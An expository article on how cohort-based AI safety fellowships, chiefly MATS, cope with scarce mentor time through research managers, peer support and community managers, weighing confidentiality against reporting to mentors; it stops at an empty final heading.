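# Research managers and layered supervision in cohort-based AI safety research programs

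## What are these programs, and why is mentor time scarce in them?

AI safety research is work on keeping advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Many people now enter the field through a cohort-based program, a research fellowship of fixed length that a group of participants starts and finishes together. Most participants are newcomers, and each works on a project under someone who already does this research. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), an overview of what people in the field have written about hiring, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish such fellowships in 2026.

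Participants in these programs are fellows. A mentor is an experienced researcher who guides the content of a fellow's research, usually while working full-time elsewhere. Some programs also employ research managers, who meet fellows regularly to discuss progress, plans, obstacles and careers, and who keep the mentors informed.

MATS, a nonprofit that works in Berkeley and London, runs one of the largest programs and has published more about its workings than any other. It takes about 300 fellows a year, according to its job notice *(Senior) Program Manager, Mentor Selection* (2026). Until recently it called them scholars. MATS used to stand for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, but its *Frequently asked questions* now gives the name as Machine Alignment Transparency and Security. Fellows work in streams, each made up of a mentor or group of mentors and the fellows they supervise.

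### From application to symposium

MATS requires only that applicants be 18 by the time the program starts. They don't need a degree or previous work in AI safety, though most of those admitted have plenty of schooling. In MATS's retrospective on its winter 2023–24 cohort, Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues reported that 28% of the 63 fellows had a doctorate or were working toward one, another 30% had a master's degree or were studying for one, and 3% had never been to college. When MATS asked fellows what they would have done that winter without the program, 24% said they would have done independent research on alignment (the part of AI safety concerned with getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) without a mentor. Another 21% would have worked at a technology company outside the field, and 13% would have done alignment research with a mentor.

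Admission to MATS resembles applying to PhD supervisors, as MATS itself says. Applicants first choose one or more of seven tracks (broad areas such as empirical research, theory, or policy and governance), answer written questions, and take a 20-minute reasoning test. Those who advance on the empirical track take one or two standardized assessments of research taste and technical skill; the coding test alone takes three to five hours. Applicants then rank the streams they would like to join. Mentors read the applications to their own streams only after this, often add an interview or a work test, and rank the people they would like to supervise. MATS uses both sets of rankings to match applicants with streams, and each successful applicant receives a single offer.

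The mentors' own tests can be demanding. For the winter of 2023–24, Neel Nanda, who studies the internal workings of neural networks, asked applicants to spend about ten hours on a small open problem and show him their progress. MATS accepted 15% of 429 applicants that winter, but mentors' individual acceptance rates ranged from 2.6% to 33%.

The main program comes next and is the first and most intensive phase of research. At MATS it now lasts 10 to 12 weeks, full time. MATS held its first autumn cohort in 2026 as part of a move to three cohorts a year. That cohort ran for ten weeks, from September 28 to December 4. Fellows received a stipend of $5,000 a month and another $8,000 a month for compute, the rented processing time they use to run experiments. The winter cohort will last 12 weeks, from January 19 to April 10, 2027. MATS will pay those fellows $6,400 a month and allow up to $16,000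 a month for compute in technical streams and $8,000 in the others. A summer cohort will follow from June 1 to August 20.

MATS also covers travel and housing, provides an office, and serves fellows lunch and dinner on weekdays. A fellow who attended from January to March 2026 writes in *MATS 9 retrospective and advice* that MATS spared fellows decisions about cooking, groceries and where to live by making arrangements that cost more but left more time for research. By this account, most fellows worked ten to twelve hours a day from Monday to Friday.

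The mentor's part looks small compared with everything else the programs offer. MATS tells fellows to expect at least one hour of meetings a week, with more frequent contact on Slack, a messaging service, but arrangements differ by stream. At the Alignment Research Center, a small theoretical group in Berkeley, two or three hours a week is not unusual. One biosecurity mentor in MATS's *Autumn 2026* listing offered half an hour each Monday and Thursday and ruled out debugging code. In the winter of 2023–24, fellows estimated how much time their mentors spent communicating with them each week in any form. The median was two hours and the average three, so a minority of fellows got much more time than the rest.

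Midway through, fellows normally submit a research plan that states the risk they want to address, how their work would reduce it, and the steps of the project. At the end, they present their results at a symposium. About three quarters then continue into an extension, a longer and less structured phase, according to MATS's (2026) guide for applicants.

### How MATS grew

MATS started in late 2021 as a project of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), a university group that works on threats to humanity's survival. SERI (2022) announced a second cohort with four weeks of part-time reading, a two-week trial project with a mentor, and, if the trial went well, eight weeks of research in Berkeley. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program*, a grant page, lists three grants for that cohort totaling $1,008,127. For the following winter, MATS lengthened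 the online training to six weeks, promised one to two hours a week with a mentor during the research phase, and offered a possible two-month extension. Weekly discussion groups held alongside the research later replaced the reading course for most fellows.

MATS had 63 fellows in the winter of 2023–24. For the summer of 2026, it planned its largest cohort up to then, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors.

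The organizers have believed from early on that "our limiting constraint is mentor time," as they wrote in 2022. For that reason, they would rather turn away a strong applicant than admit a weak one, who would use up irreplaceable mentor hours. They also promised mentors wide freedom to run things their own way and to leave the program whenever they liked.

### What one more fellow costs

Most mentors have jobs at AI companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, or at research nonprofits such as Redwood Research, and they supervise fellows on top of that work. *MATS 9 retrospective and advice*, written by a fellow, describes mentors as unavailable by default, apart from a weekly project update and occasional free time on Slack. Replying quickly to a mentor's message helped a lot, because the mentor might be unavailable an hour later. The retrospective also likens MATS to a broker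 between independent mentors and independent fellows. That seems right, since MATS can recruit mentors and make the work pleasant for them, but it can't require a researcher at another organization to make time for fellows.

A mentor who gives each of four fellows two hours a week spends a full working day on mentoring, unless some of those hours are group meetings.

Rocket and colleagues asked mentors in the winter 2023–24 MATS program what they were giving up. Of these mentors, 95% said that time spent on an additional fellow would have come at the expense of progress on their own projects, and 20% said it would have come at the expense of their other fellows. Of those who answered a question about how they would have spent the winter if they had not taken part, 74% would have put the mentoring time into the same projects they pursued outside MATS. The other 26% would have spent some of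 it on projects they had no room for during the program.

These are the best figures available on the question, but they come from very few people. The retrospective gives the number of mentors as 20 in one place and 23 in another, so a single answer changes any of the percentages by four or five points. A bigger limitation is that the answers show that another fellow would have taken some of a mentor's time, but not how much. A mentor who would lose twenty minutes a week and one who would lose a day could both have ticked the same box. Some of that time would not have gone into research anyway, because some mentors said they would have mentored for a different program that winter.

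Supervision can also advance a mentor's own research, since fellows often work on the mentor's agenda. The 2022 organizers hoped fellows would be directly useful as research assistants. If fellows helped enough to make up for the time spent supervising them, mentors would have little reason to ration that time. But in winter 2023–24, many fewer mentors reported that the program had advanced their specific agenda than had expected it to. Rocket and colleagues attribute this mainly to first-time mentors who had hoped for more than was achievable in ten weeks. Mentors did value other things, such as helping new researchers and practicing supervision, but these don't make up for lost research time.

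Selection also takes up mentor time, before fellows arrive. In the winter of 2023–24, MATS hired CodeSignal, a testing company, to check applicants' programming, but could pay to test only 20 to 32% of each mentor's applicants. Mentors therefore had to review every application by hand to choose whom to test. MATS now gives standardized assessments on the empirical track before mentors review applications, which relieves mentors of part of this work.

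### Money and other limits

In the winter of 2023–24, however, money rather than mentor time limited the size of the MATS cohort. MATS could not afford as many fellows as its mentors wanted, so its leadership allocated places based on how much it thought one more fellow would add to each stream, up to a cap that each mentor had set. Most mentors received fewer fellows than they had asked for. MATS had lowered the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour after many former fellows said in a survey that they would have come for less. This change alone made room for about 18 more people.

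Most of the mentors who told MATS that another fellow would set back their own work were still willing to take one. They may have thought a fellow was worth the setback, but their willingness means the survey can't show that mentor time limited the number of fellows that winter. Rocket and colleagues read the survey similarly, and expected the hours per fellow to become the limit in later cohorts if better funding brought more mentors up to their caps.

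In late 2025 John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS and found that a shortage of senior people who can supervise others was a major bottleneck for technical organizations. Even where there was money, each senior researcher could take on only a few juniors before the quality of supervision fell. Organizations responded by hiring people who needed almost no supervision, which makes it harder for anyone else to get the experience they need to become a supervisor. Teichman's report summarizes interviewees' impressions and doesn't measure how many juniors is too many, but it does explain why extra funding would not solve the problem quickly, since a grant can pay for more stipends next season but an experienced mentor takes years to train.

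Mentor time is not the only limit on these programs. In its September 2026 job notice, MATS lists funding, office space, housing and research management capacity as constraints that can force it to reallocate fellows among mentors during a cycle. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, even though many also turn away more than 97% of applicants. It suggests that suitable applicants for governance programs may be hard to find, and notes that programs with thousands of applications have very little time to read each one. More mentor hours would not fix that selection problem.

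Mentor time is the hardest part of a program to increase, and programs have added four kinds of support around it. Research managers follow each project from week to week, help fellows who are stuck, and take on coaching and coordination that might otherwise fall to the mentor. Peers who share an office, and often housing, give one another feedback and answer questions that don't need a senior researcher. An initial scoping period lets fellows try out ideas before they and their mentor commit to a project. At MATS, an extension gives selected fellows another 6 to 12 months to finish their research, with more independence from the mentor than in the main program.

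## How did optional coaching turn into research management?

MATS began coaching fellows in the winter of 2022–23. It called the service Scholar Support, and fellows could use it as much or as little as they liked. A year later MATS replaced most of it with research management.

### Scholar Support

In the summer of 2023, MATS had 60 fellows, 15 mentors and five Scholar Support coaches. Fellows could book one-to-one sessions on choosing a research direction, getting more done, planning a career, or communicating better with a mentor. Coaches also helped fellows prepare for mentor meetings, resolve conflicts with other fellows, and stick to goals they had set. Rocket and colleagues point out that mentors often do some of this work by default, but MATS wanted mentors to spend their limited time on technical advice.

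MATS deliberately kept coaches apart from mentors, so coaches normally met with fellows and MATS's leadership but not with mentors. A mentor's endorsement helps decide whether a fellow gets into the extension and may influence outside funders, so fellows have a reason to hide problems from their mentor. MATS called the separation between the people who help a fellow and the people who judge them an "air gap". According to *Job ad SERI MATS is still hiring for our summer program* (2023), coaches had to keep confidences and needed a fellow's permission to take a concern to the executive team. MATS considered broad technical knowledge of AI a bonus in applicants.

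Of the 60 fellows, 49 booked at least one session, and 35 of those returned for another. They had 197 meetings totaling 160 hours, an average of about 50 minutes each. Ten fellows accounted for half of those hours, averaging about eight hours each, or an hour a week during the eight-week research phase. The other 39 averaged two hours over the whole summer.

A shortage of coaches probably doesn't explain this. The 160 hours, spread over five coaches and eight weeks, come to four hours of meetings per coach per week, and MATS had advertised the job at 20 to 40 hours. The coaches also ran workshops and office hours, but they could probably have fitted in more sessions if fellows had asked.

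We can't tell from the booking figures whether such uneven use was a problem. Perhaps ten fellows needed a lot of help and the rest needed little, in which case the coaching hours went mostly to those who needed them. But some fellows who needed help may have stayed away because they were busy, hadn't noticed that anything was wrong, or thought coaching was for people in trouble.

Two fellows with the same mentor could book different coaches. If both were stuck because their mentor had changed direction without explaining why, each coach would hear about only one confused fellow and wouldn't know that the whole stream had the same problem. Coaches looked for trends across the cohort and raised them with their own team or with management, but none of them was responsible for following a particular stream. There was also no regular way for mentors to learn what the coaches knew, or for coaches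 to learn what a mentor wanted from a project, which often changes as the research goes on.

MATS's staff also noticed that fellows lacked someone to help them debug code, teach them software tools or answer their questions about machine learning. Only some mentors did this, and it wasn't part of the coaches' job.

### The pilot with Ethan Perez

MATS tried a different arrangement, only for Ethan Perez's fellows, during the extension that began in September 2023. Its program coordinator in London designed the arrangement with Perez, a researcher at Anthropic who had first mentored for MATS that summer.

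A MATS staff member acting as research manager held a mandatory weekly meeting with each of these fellows. The manager asked how the project was going, what was holding it up most, whether the fellow's compute use or needs had changed, and whether the fellow had any feedback for Perez. The last question let fellows criticize their mentor without having to raise the subject themselves.

The manager then condensed the answers into a weekly written report for Perez on how each project was progressing and where his fellows were having trouble. The manager met all of Perez's fellows, and so could also see when several of them had the same difficulty. One research manager had fellows edit the reports before Perez received them, so they could correct mistakes and take out anything they would rather tell him themselves.

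Perez said the notes were "adding like... almost all of the value of my 1:1 check-ins" with fellows. The notes included points he would have liked to know earlier, and he wished the arrangement had started sooner. Rocket and colleagues write that the pilot went better than MATS had expected, and that MATS adopted research management more widely because of this success.

That is weak support for the decision. Perez helped design the arrangement he was praising, and he took an unusual interest in how MATS worked, even suggesting the coding tests it introduced for applicants that winter. His comment is good evidence that he found the reports useful, but it can't show whether his fellows did better research. The pilot also took place in an extension, when mentors are less involved. Bartsch (2025), in *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*, reports that research management was more helpful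 in the extension than in the main program, largely for this reason. A mentor who already sees fellows several times a week would presumably learn less from a written summary.

Still, the experiment required few resources and addressed a plausible problem. MATS could reasonably try it on a larger scale without first proving that it worked, as long as it then checked the results.

### Research management becomes the default

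MATS originally planned to add research management to Scholar Support for the winter of 2023–24. After the pilot, it instead replaced most Scholar Support with research management, though some mentors had no research manager that winter.

Of the 56 fellows who answered MATS's final winter survey, 92% had met a research manager at least once. In the summer, 82% of fellows had booked a Scholar Support session. The increase may not be real, because seven of the winter's 63 fellows didn't answer the survey, and if none of them had met a research manager, the share for the whole cohort would also be about 82%. A single meeting is also a poor measure of either service. If the new design did what MATS wanted, the main difference would be that fellows who would have seen a coach only once or twice now had regular meetings, which the 92% figure doesn't measure.

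The London extension, where the pilot had started, adopted the role formally in 2024. Bartsch describes the autumn 2023 version as novel and experimental. For the April to July 2024 extension, MATS expanded the London team to two full-time staff, who offered research management to all fellows by default and worked more closely with mentors. About 16 of the 36 fellows in that extension were based in London. Research managers met fellows weekly and became more involved in their projects, especially by helping them prepare conference papers. MATS still offers fellows dedicated research management.

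MATS had changed how meetings came about, what they covered and who learned of the results. It made all three changes together in both the pilot and the winter, so we can't tell from its experience how much each one helped. But each change has its own rationale and drawbacks.

### From booking to default

Under Scholar Support, a fellow had to recognize a problem, decide that a coach could help, and make an appointment. With research management's regular meetings, MATS's staff no longer had to wait for fellows to come to them with a problem, which they saw as a major advantage.

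This helped one winter fellow, whose research manager kept asking what exactly was slowing them down. During these conversations, the fellow realized that the cause was near-constant lack of sleep. People are unlikely to book a session about a problem they haven't noticed.

Rocket and colleagues also give a reputational reason. Fellows are sometimes reluctant to ask a mentor for more help because asking may make them look weak to someone who will evaluate them. If everyone has a research manager, seeing one reveals nothing about how a fellow is doing. This is a good argument for giving fellows someone other than the mentor to turn to, but a less convincing one for replacing Scholar Support, which was already confidential.

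Default meetings also take up the time of people who don't need them. An experienced researcher who worked alone that winter found the advice on the research plan useful but thought the rest of the meetings were not a great use of time. MATS had a similar problem with its weekly discussion groups on AI safety strategy, which fellows attended by default that winter. More than half of the fellows wanted fewer of them, and MATS decided to make the groups opt-in for the next cohort. The organizers thought that research management, unlike the discussion groups, was worth an hour of nearly everyone's time.

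Offering help by default also doesn't guarantee that fellows will use it well. The pilot had required fellows to attend, but in the 2024 extension they could decide whether and how to use their research manager. Some, especially junior fellows who had seldom worked with a manager, didn't know what to ask for. Bartsch reports feedback from that cohort that managers should be more proactive so that fellows wouldn't "fall through the cracks." The same worry had counted against Scholar Support. Bartsch had only 16 responses to one survey and 18 to a later round of surveys and interviews. That is too few to tell how common the problem was, but enough to show that offering help to everyone hadn't removed it.

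### From coaching to research questions

Scholar Support sessions often dealt with matters outside the research itself, such as time management and accountability. A fellow could improve their weekly schedule and still spend the week on an experiment that could not work. In the pilot, the research manager started with the project and its obstacles, and discussed personal habits if they turned out to be one of those obstacles.

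A manager has to understand something about research to ask useful questions about a project and recognize a worrying answer, and this affected hiring. In June 2023, MATS treated technical knowledge as a bonus for coaches. By the following spring, it planned to hire three or four more research managers for the summer and said previous research experience would be a key factor in choosing them.

The change did less for fellows who needed technical help. A research manager can learn that a fellow has spent a week on a software bug and tell the mentor, but may be unable to fix the bug. Bartsch found that fellows in the 2024 extension often had to work out research methods and details of machine learning code by trial and error. Most saw this as a normal part of learning to do research, but others wanted technical mentoring or someone to program with.

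Staff continued to coach fellows after MATS made the project the starting point of the meetings. Fellows that winter thanked their research managers for career advice, emotional support and a nudge to do things they had been putting off, all of which could easily have been part of a Scholar Support session. The blog post *What I like about MATS and Research Management* favors the name "research coach" for the role.

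### From the fellow alone to fellow and mentor

The most disputable change was to have research managers summarize problems and trends for mentors, with the fellows' consent. MATS had come to think that strict confidentiality was too restrictive. Mentors would benefit from knowing how their fellows were doing, and fellows would benefit from talking to someone who understood their mentor's goals.

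One mentor in the winter program switched from group to individual meetings after a research manager passed on feedback from the fellows. Under Scholar Support, a coach could have encouraged the fellows to give the mentor this feedback themselves, but they might not have.

However, the original reason for the air gap still applied, because mentors still helped decide who continued into the extension. A struggling fellow now regularly meets with someone who also writes to the mentor, so the fellow may say that everything is fine. If that happens often, the mentor gets a reassuring report and the fellow gets no help, which is worse than the old arrangement.

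Asking for consent only partly reduces this risk, because a mentor who gets weekly reports may notice when one is unusually vague. MATS also kept a separate community manager, whom fellows could see about emotional difficulties or conflicts, including conflicts with their mentor. That doesn't settle what fellows should do about less sensitive problems, such as losing interest in the project, which a mentor would want to know about and a fellow might prefer to keep quiet. Managers in most workplaces both support and evaluate their staff, and people still talk to them, so the loss of privacy may be tolerable. It is probably worth it for fellows who would otherwise have told nobody about their problems.

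Putting one person in charge of a stream also helps only with what that person can see. In the 2024 extension, some new fellows set out to build on earlier research by a former fellow, but nobody introduced them to the former fellow early on. Bartsch estimates that an introduction could have saved several weeks of work. A research manager can make such connections among the projects they handle, but would struggle to do so across entire cohorts.

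Researchers also need to learn how to keep a busy supervisor informed, and they get less practice if someone else writes the weekly report. A research manager could write the reports at first and gradually hand the task over to the fellow. MATS staff took this idea seriously but doubted that fellows should spend much of a ten-week program on it when they were already short of time to finish a project. They thought a workshop near the end of the main program, or practice during the extension, would fit better.

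## What does a research manager do, and what is left to the mentor?

A research manager at MATS writes in *Advice for budding research managers/coaches after 6 months* that, by default, the mentor and fellow meet for 30 minutes a week and discuss only what research the fellow has done and what to do next. The research manager works with the fellow on "literally everything else."

That is roughly right, though MATS tells fellows to expect an hour a week rather than half an hour, and in practice the two jobs overlap. Research managers comment on experiments and papers, and some mentors help with careers and morale. The table shows who usually does what at MATS, based mainly on Cameron Holmes's *About my Job*, an account of research management in the London office in 2025, and MATS's *Research Manager* (2026), the current job notice.

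| Task | Mentor | Research manager | Shared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research direction | Shapes, assigns or approves it | Asks whether it is workable and would reduce risk | Yes; the mentor leads |
| Experiment design | Gives technical advice and interprets results | Talks plans through and looks for flaws | Yes; the mentor leads |
| Project planning | Sets research priorities | Helps turn them into steps and deadlines | Yes; the manager leads |
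| Accountability | Hears about progress at meetings | Agrees on weekly goals and follows them up | Mostly the manager |
| Drafts | Judges the content | Comments on drafts and explains what MATS expects | Yes |
| Conflicts | May help, or may be a party to the conflict | Helps resolve them or refers them | With the community manager |
| Well-being | No set role | Asks about it regularly | With the community manager |
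| Careers | Gives references and sometimes advice | Discusses options, applications and interviews | Yes |
| Compute | No set role | Helps with setup and requests | With other MATS staff |
| Paperwork | No set role | Explains procedures and chases problems | With other MATS staff |

### Where the jobs overlap

Mentors are primarily responsible for research direction, and research managers contribute mainly by asking questions. Holmes asked whether a direction was workable and still served the goals of AI safety, and commented on which experiments to run. Holmes calls this "pseudo-mentorship" and says the extension can offer more room for it.

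Some managers are more involved in the research. Daniel Filan, a senior research manager with a PhD in AI from Berkeley, co-authored one fellow's paper. He describes the job in a MATS recruiting post, along with Jeffrey Heninger, a former fusion physicist, and Avery Griffin, a former fellow who later worked as a research manager.

A manager may also have to fill in for a distant mentor. One fellow in the winter of 2023–24 had a mentor who knew the project only at a high level. The fellow told Rocket and colleagues that guidance from the research manager, another fellow and conversations around the office had been enough, but that more involvement from the mentor would still have been useful.

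Written work is easier to divide between the two. One mentor that winter was short of time and let the research manager help with the reports MATS required, because the manager knew what they should look like. The mentor could then concentrate on the content.

Career support is harder for a mentor to hand over to a research manager. The manager can explain the options, read an application and hold a mock interview, and will usually raise the subject even if the fellow doesn't. But a newcomer also needs a reference from someone who can vouch for their research. *MATS 9 retrospective and advice* recommends working on the project during the main program instead of applying for jobs, because a good reference from the mentor is much more valuable to someone with few publications.

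Other staff increasingly handle compute and paperwork, rather than the research manager or the mentor. In the winter of 2023–24, one research manager helped a fellow set up cloud computing. MATS has since advertised a specialized job handling compute, and MATS's *Office Manager (London)* assigns access cards and much of the fellows' day-to-day administration to an office manager. In early 2026, fellows could use a single form to report a leak or ask for a different monitor. The research manager is still useful to a fellow who doesn't know whom to ask.

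How much of this support a fellow gets depends on the fellow. Heninger found that some fellows wanted to dig into the details of their research topic, some needed help with scheduling, and others mostly needed to talk about the strain of an intensive program. Holmes did little more with some fellows than check their progress each week.

What a research manager does also depends on the manager. Staff at MATS have compared their strengths by dividing 15 points among four skills. Holmes gave six points to people management, four to research supervision, three to project management and two to life coaching. Colleagues divided theirs very differently. MATS now looks for managers with expertise in theory, engineering, management or communication, so two fellows in the same cohort can have research managers with quite different strengths.

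### One fellow's week

Holmes spent about an hour and a half a week on each fellow, mostly during the extension. About 30 minutes of this was a one-to-one meeting, where Holmes asked how the fellow and the project were doing, talked through the latest results and next experiments, and looked for weaknesses in the plan. They then set goals for the following week and worked on any upcoming research plan or symposium.

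To prepare for the fellow's meeting with the mentor, Holmes and the fellow also went over what the fellow was unsure about and what they needed from the mentor. A fellow who arrives with one clear decision to make can get a useful answer in half an hour. Without that preparation, the fellow may spend most of the meeting explaining what they did last week.

Holmes spent the other hour or so on follow-up, and described this work as "lumpy". One week it might be a reimbursement problem, and the next a full draft of a paper. Holmes also commented on project plans and job applications, raised fellows' problems with the rest of MATS, and edited the meeting notes into either a summary or a shorter progress update for the mentor, with anything sensitive removed.

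Research managers meet weekly with most mentors as well as most fellows, according to MATS's *Winter 2026*, a description of that season's program. They can help a mentor plan around MATS's deadlines or run a planning session for the whole stream. Holmes aimed to let mentors and fellows spend their time together on research while someone else handled the rest.

Filan suggests that a manager has about six fellows. At Holmes's rate, six fellows would take nine hours a week, not counting meetings with mentors. Research managers spend much of the remaining time on MATS's internal projects. Holmes's included setting up a catering system, drafting policies and looking for new offices.

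### An invented example

Suppose a fellow named Dana is testing whether one AI model can spot bugs that another has planted in code. The first model catches 97% of them. Dana expected it to miss many more and has spent nine days making the bugs subtler, but the catch rate hasn't changed.

At their weekly meeting, Dana's research manager asks what she has learned since the last one. She has run eleven more versions and learned almost nothing. The manager asks what result would persuade her to stop, and she doesn't have an answer. Together they come up with two explanations. The model may really be good at finding bugs, or something about the planted bugs may be giving them away. The manager doesn't know how to tell which is right.

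Dana also mentions that she has slept badly since a breakup and that she put off telling her mentor about the problem because she was afraid of looking slow.

Dana and the manager write a note to the mentor together. It includes the 97% figure, the nine days, the two explanations, and a request to decide at the next meeting whether to continue. They leave out the breakup and the bad sleep. Dana also wants to leave out her fear of looking slow, but agrees that the manager can ask the mentor to reply quickly on Slack when she gets stuck.

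The mentor reads the note before the meeting and asks to see ten of the planted bugs. All ten have the same odd style of comment beside them. The mentor tells Dana to strip out the comments and rerun the test before changing anything else. A week later, the research manager checks that she has done it and asks how she is sleeping.

In this story, the manager noticed that the experiment had stalled and got a precise question to the mentor, who knew what to look for. A manager with more experience of such experiments might have asked to see the bugs and saved Dana a few days. If the manager had asked only whether she was on schedule, the two of them might have planned another eleven versions.

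### What reaches the mentor

Holmes removes sensitive material from the notes as a second safeguard after the fellow's consent, but this relies on the manager to recognize what is sensitive.

A manager can easily recognize that health and relationships are sensitive, but other cases are harder to judge. If a fellow admits to not understanding the paper their project builds on, the manager might see a routine obstacle that the mentor could clear up in ten minutes, while the fellow might be mortified to find it in the notes. It would be safer for the manager to ask at the end of each meeting whether the fellow wants anything left out.

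Other matters are sensitive because they affect the mentor. A fellow may be thinking of leaving the project, or may find the mentor's feedback discouraging. The fellow will probably say less next time if the manager passes this on without permission, but if the manager keeps quiet, the mentor goes on planning around a project that may be about to end. Usually the best a manager can do is help the fellow raise the matter with the mentor, or agree with the fellow on a milder version to put in the notes.

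Fellows have good reason to be careful about what they tell a mentor whose endorsement and reference they need. The problems a mentor could most easily solve, such as a gap in the fellow's knowledge or a week wasted on the wrong experiment, are often the ones that make the fellow look least impressive.

Mentors value the notes because fellows hold things back. One mentor told Rocket and colleagues that it was nice to have a check on anything the fellow wasn't saying directly but the mentor ought to know. Another learned from the research manager about small problems and dissatisfactions that they would otherwise have discovered much later or not at all, and dealt with them at the next meeting.

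### Is the research manager a neutral confidant?

A research manager works for the organization that selects fellows for the extension, so a fellow might wonder whether admitting to a bad month will count against them.

Formally, the research manager's opinion shouldn't affect whether a fellow is selected for the extension, since MATS does not list it among the criteria. MATS (2026) told applicants that selection depends on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the work fellows submit during the main program. Reviewers don't know whose work they are reading, and fellows don't know who reviewed it. According to MATS's *Program Manager* (2026), a notice for jobs on the extension, program staff coordinate the reviewers, while research managers "own the individual fellow relationship."

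This arrangement is sensible and makes a research manager much safer to confide in than a mentor. But information can still informally reach people who have power over a fellow.

What a research manager learns about a fellow can reach the program's directors. *Senior Research Manager* (2025), a MATS job notice, lists a weekly meeting in which senior managers tell the research director or the London director about fellows and projects at risk. This is presumably so that those fellows can get help, and a manager who could tell nobody about a failing project would be of little use. *Advice for budding research managers/coaches after 6 months* also describes the role as a way for MATS to keep track of fellows' engagement. Neither this notice nor MATS's other notice for research managers specifies what they should keep from the directors. A fellow may have agreed to what the manager tells the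 mentor without thinking about what the manager tells MATS.

Roles can also overlap. MATS's staff profile *Henning Bartsch* describes Bartsch as both the Extension Lead and a research manager who coaches fellows. This doesn't mean Bartsch judges the same fellows, and double-blind review would limit the harm if that happened. Still, a fellow hoping to get into the extension could hardly see the person who runs it as a disinterested listener.

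I think research managers find it harder to stay neutral in disputes between fellows and mentors, because MATS needs both. *MATS 9 retrospective and advice* describes research managers as MATS's representatives in dealings between fellows and mentors. A good mentor may return for several cohorts, while most fellows leave within a year or so. A research manager may sympathize with the fellow but still be reluctant to upset a mentor whom MATS would struggle to replace.

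Holmes believes a research manager's core responsibility is to their fellows, which includes arguing for their interests within MATS. A fellow in the winter of 2023–24 said the most useful thing about research management was having someone they could safely talk to about dilemmas and confusions. So fellows can and do trust their managers, but a manager is more accurately seen as an ally with obligations to an employer than as a neutral party.

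A fellow can take a complaint about a research manager, or something they don't want the whole staff to know, to someone else. For winter 2026, MATS offered one feedback form that all its staff could read and another that went only to the two co-executive directors. Fellows could also contact the board.

### The community manager

MATS employs separate community managers to look after fellows' welfare. *Community Manager (Berkeley)* (2026), a MATS job description, says the work includes one-to-one meetings, emotional support, mediating conflicts, and organizing social events. Applicants should be comfortable with confidential information, and MATS looks for experience in areas such as counseling and coaching. Community managers report to a community lead, while senior research managers deal with the directors responsible for research.

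The separation follows the same reasoning as Scholar Support's air gap. In the winter of 2023–24, MATS aimed to keep evaluation and welfare apart "when appropriate." A fellow with depression could tell the community manager without also telling the person who discussed their experiments with them every week.

Rocket and colleagues report that 67% of fellows met the community manager just once that winter, while a few went often. When MATS asked fellows how many productive hours the support had gained them, the median answer was zero but the total was 170, so the service shouldn't be judged by its median user. One fellow said the community manager had noticed they were overworked, told them to take a break, and suggested people to talk to about whether their research could be misused. Several who hadn't needed help said they were glad to know it was there.

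A senior research manager should promptly tell the community lead about conflicts and concerns about fellows' welfare, and community managers work with research managers when a fellow's needs call for it. This contact is hard to avoid, because a fellow who is too ill to work needs a new project plan as well as medical care. But the research manager can usually change the plan without knowing the diagnosis, so a community manager who passes on only "she needs two lighter weeks" keeps most of the benefit of separating welfare support from research management.

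MATS's London office got its own community manager later than Berkeley did. The job advertisement, *Community Manager, London*, describes the post as the first community job in that office, and MATS's *Roisin Morrison* shows that MATS has since filled it. Holmes's list of services for London fellows in 2025 includes well-being checks and coaching. Research managers there probably handled more personal problems than they would have if the office had had a community manager.

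Even when a mentor and a research manager are both available, a fellow has to decide which of them to confide in. Research managers ask about well-being every week, and a fellow who likes their research manager will probably answer honestly. MATS can't stop fellows from doing this and shouldn't try. It would help to tell fellows at the start what the mentor and the research manager might each pass on, and to whom.

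### How much technical knowledge does the job need?

Holmes, who came to MATS after ten years as a technical product manager in finance, argues that a research manager often doesn't need a deep technical understanding of a fellow's work. Sometimes it is enough to think of the work as "The Project With Alice" and ask what matters most, how the collaboration is going, and what the fellow is unsure about. A manager who knows no machine learning can still discover that two people have different ideas of who is writing the paper, which can cause a project to fail.

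The managers at MATS set a stricter standard in their recruiting post. They write that research managers need relevant domain knowledge and research experience to give helpful feedback, and that being friendly and supportive is not enough without a technical background. They add that research managers often have advanced degrees in technical fields.

Both sides want a manager who knows the field, but they disagree about whether that manager must have done research. When a reader asked what makes someone a good fit for the job, Holmes replied that a manager should have a broad understanding of AI safety research and an interest in keeping up with it. Holmes also spent four of those 15 skill points on research supervision, more than on project management or life coaching.

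MATS's current notice requires two to five years' experience in some combination of project management, research management, people management, technical research, policy work and mentoring. A PhD or similar research experience is a plus but not required. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group, was hiring a manager for its affiliates in 2026. CLR's *Open Position* similarly requires enough exposure to the subject to engage usefully with affiliates' work, but not deep prior involvement.

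Many of the people MATS hires well exceed these minimums. One senior research manager in London, Keivan Navaie, is also a professor of AI at Lancaster University. Another, Perusha Moodley, has a PhD in deep reinforcement learning (training AI systems by trial and error) and 18 years of experience as a software developer.

Mentors lean toward wanting research managers with more expertise. In the winter of 2023–24, 40% of mentors who worked with research managers suggested that their manager could have more research experience. Judging by how many answered other questions about the service, that is probably about six people. It was also an easy improvement to suggest, because MATS didn't ask mentors to choose between research experience and other qualities, such as patience.

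ERA, a Cambridge fellowship for research on risks to humanity's survival, surveyed its fellows after its 2023 program. Some said their manager's knowledge of the subject had profoundly shaped their project, while others had little need for it. Most thought it was considerably more useful to discuss the details of their research with their mentor than with their manager, but still found the discussions with their manager somewhat useful.

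I think Holmes is right about fellows with an attentive mentor. They already have someone to catch technical mistakes, and another half-expert opinion may only confuse them. But a fellow who hears from their mentor for twenty minutes a week would benefit from a manager who can tell when an experiment is uninformative. Holmes's experience counts against this, since it comes mostly from the extension, when fellows see less of their mentors and you would expect technical knowledge to matter most.

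Research managers on a team can also share their expertise. Holmes notes that some offer engineering help or review code. A fellow with a generalist manager could see one of them for an hour about a software problem, if the fellow's own manager recognizes that it needs an engineer. Recognizing this takes some technical knowledge, but much less than solving the problem.

### Support and challenge

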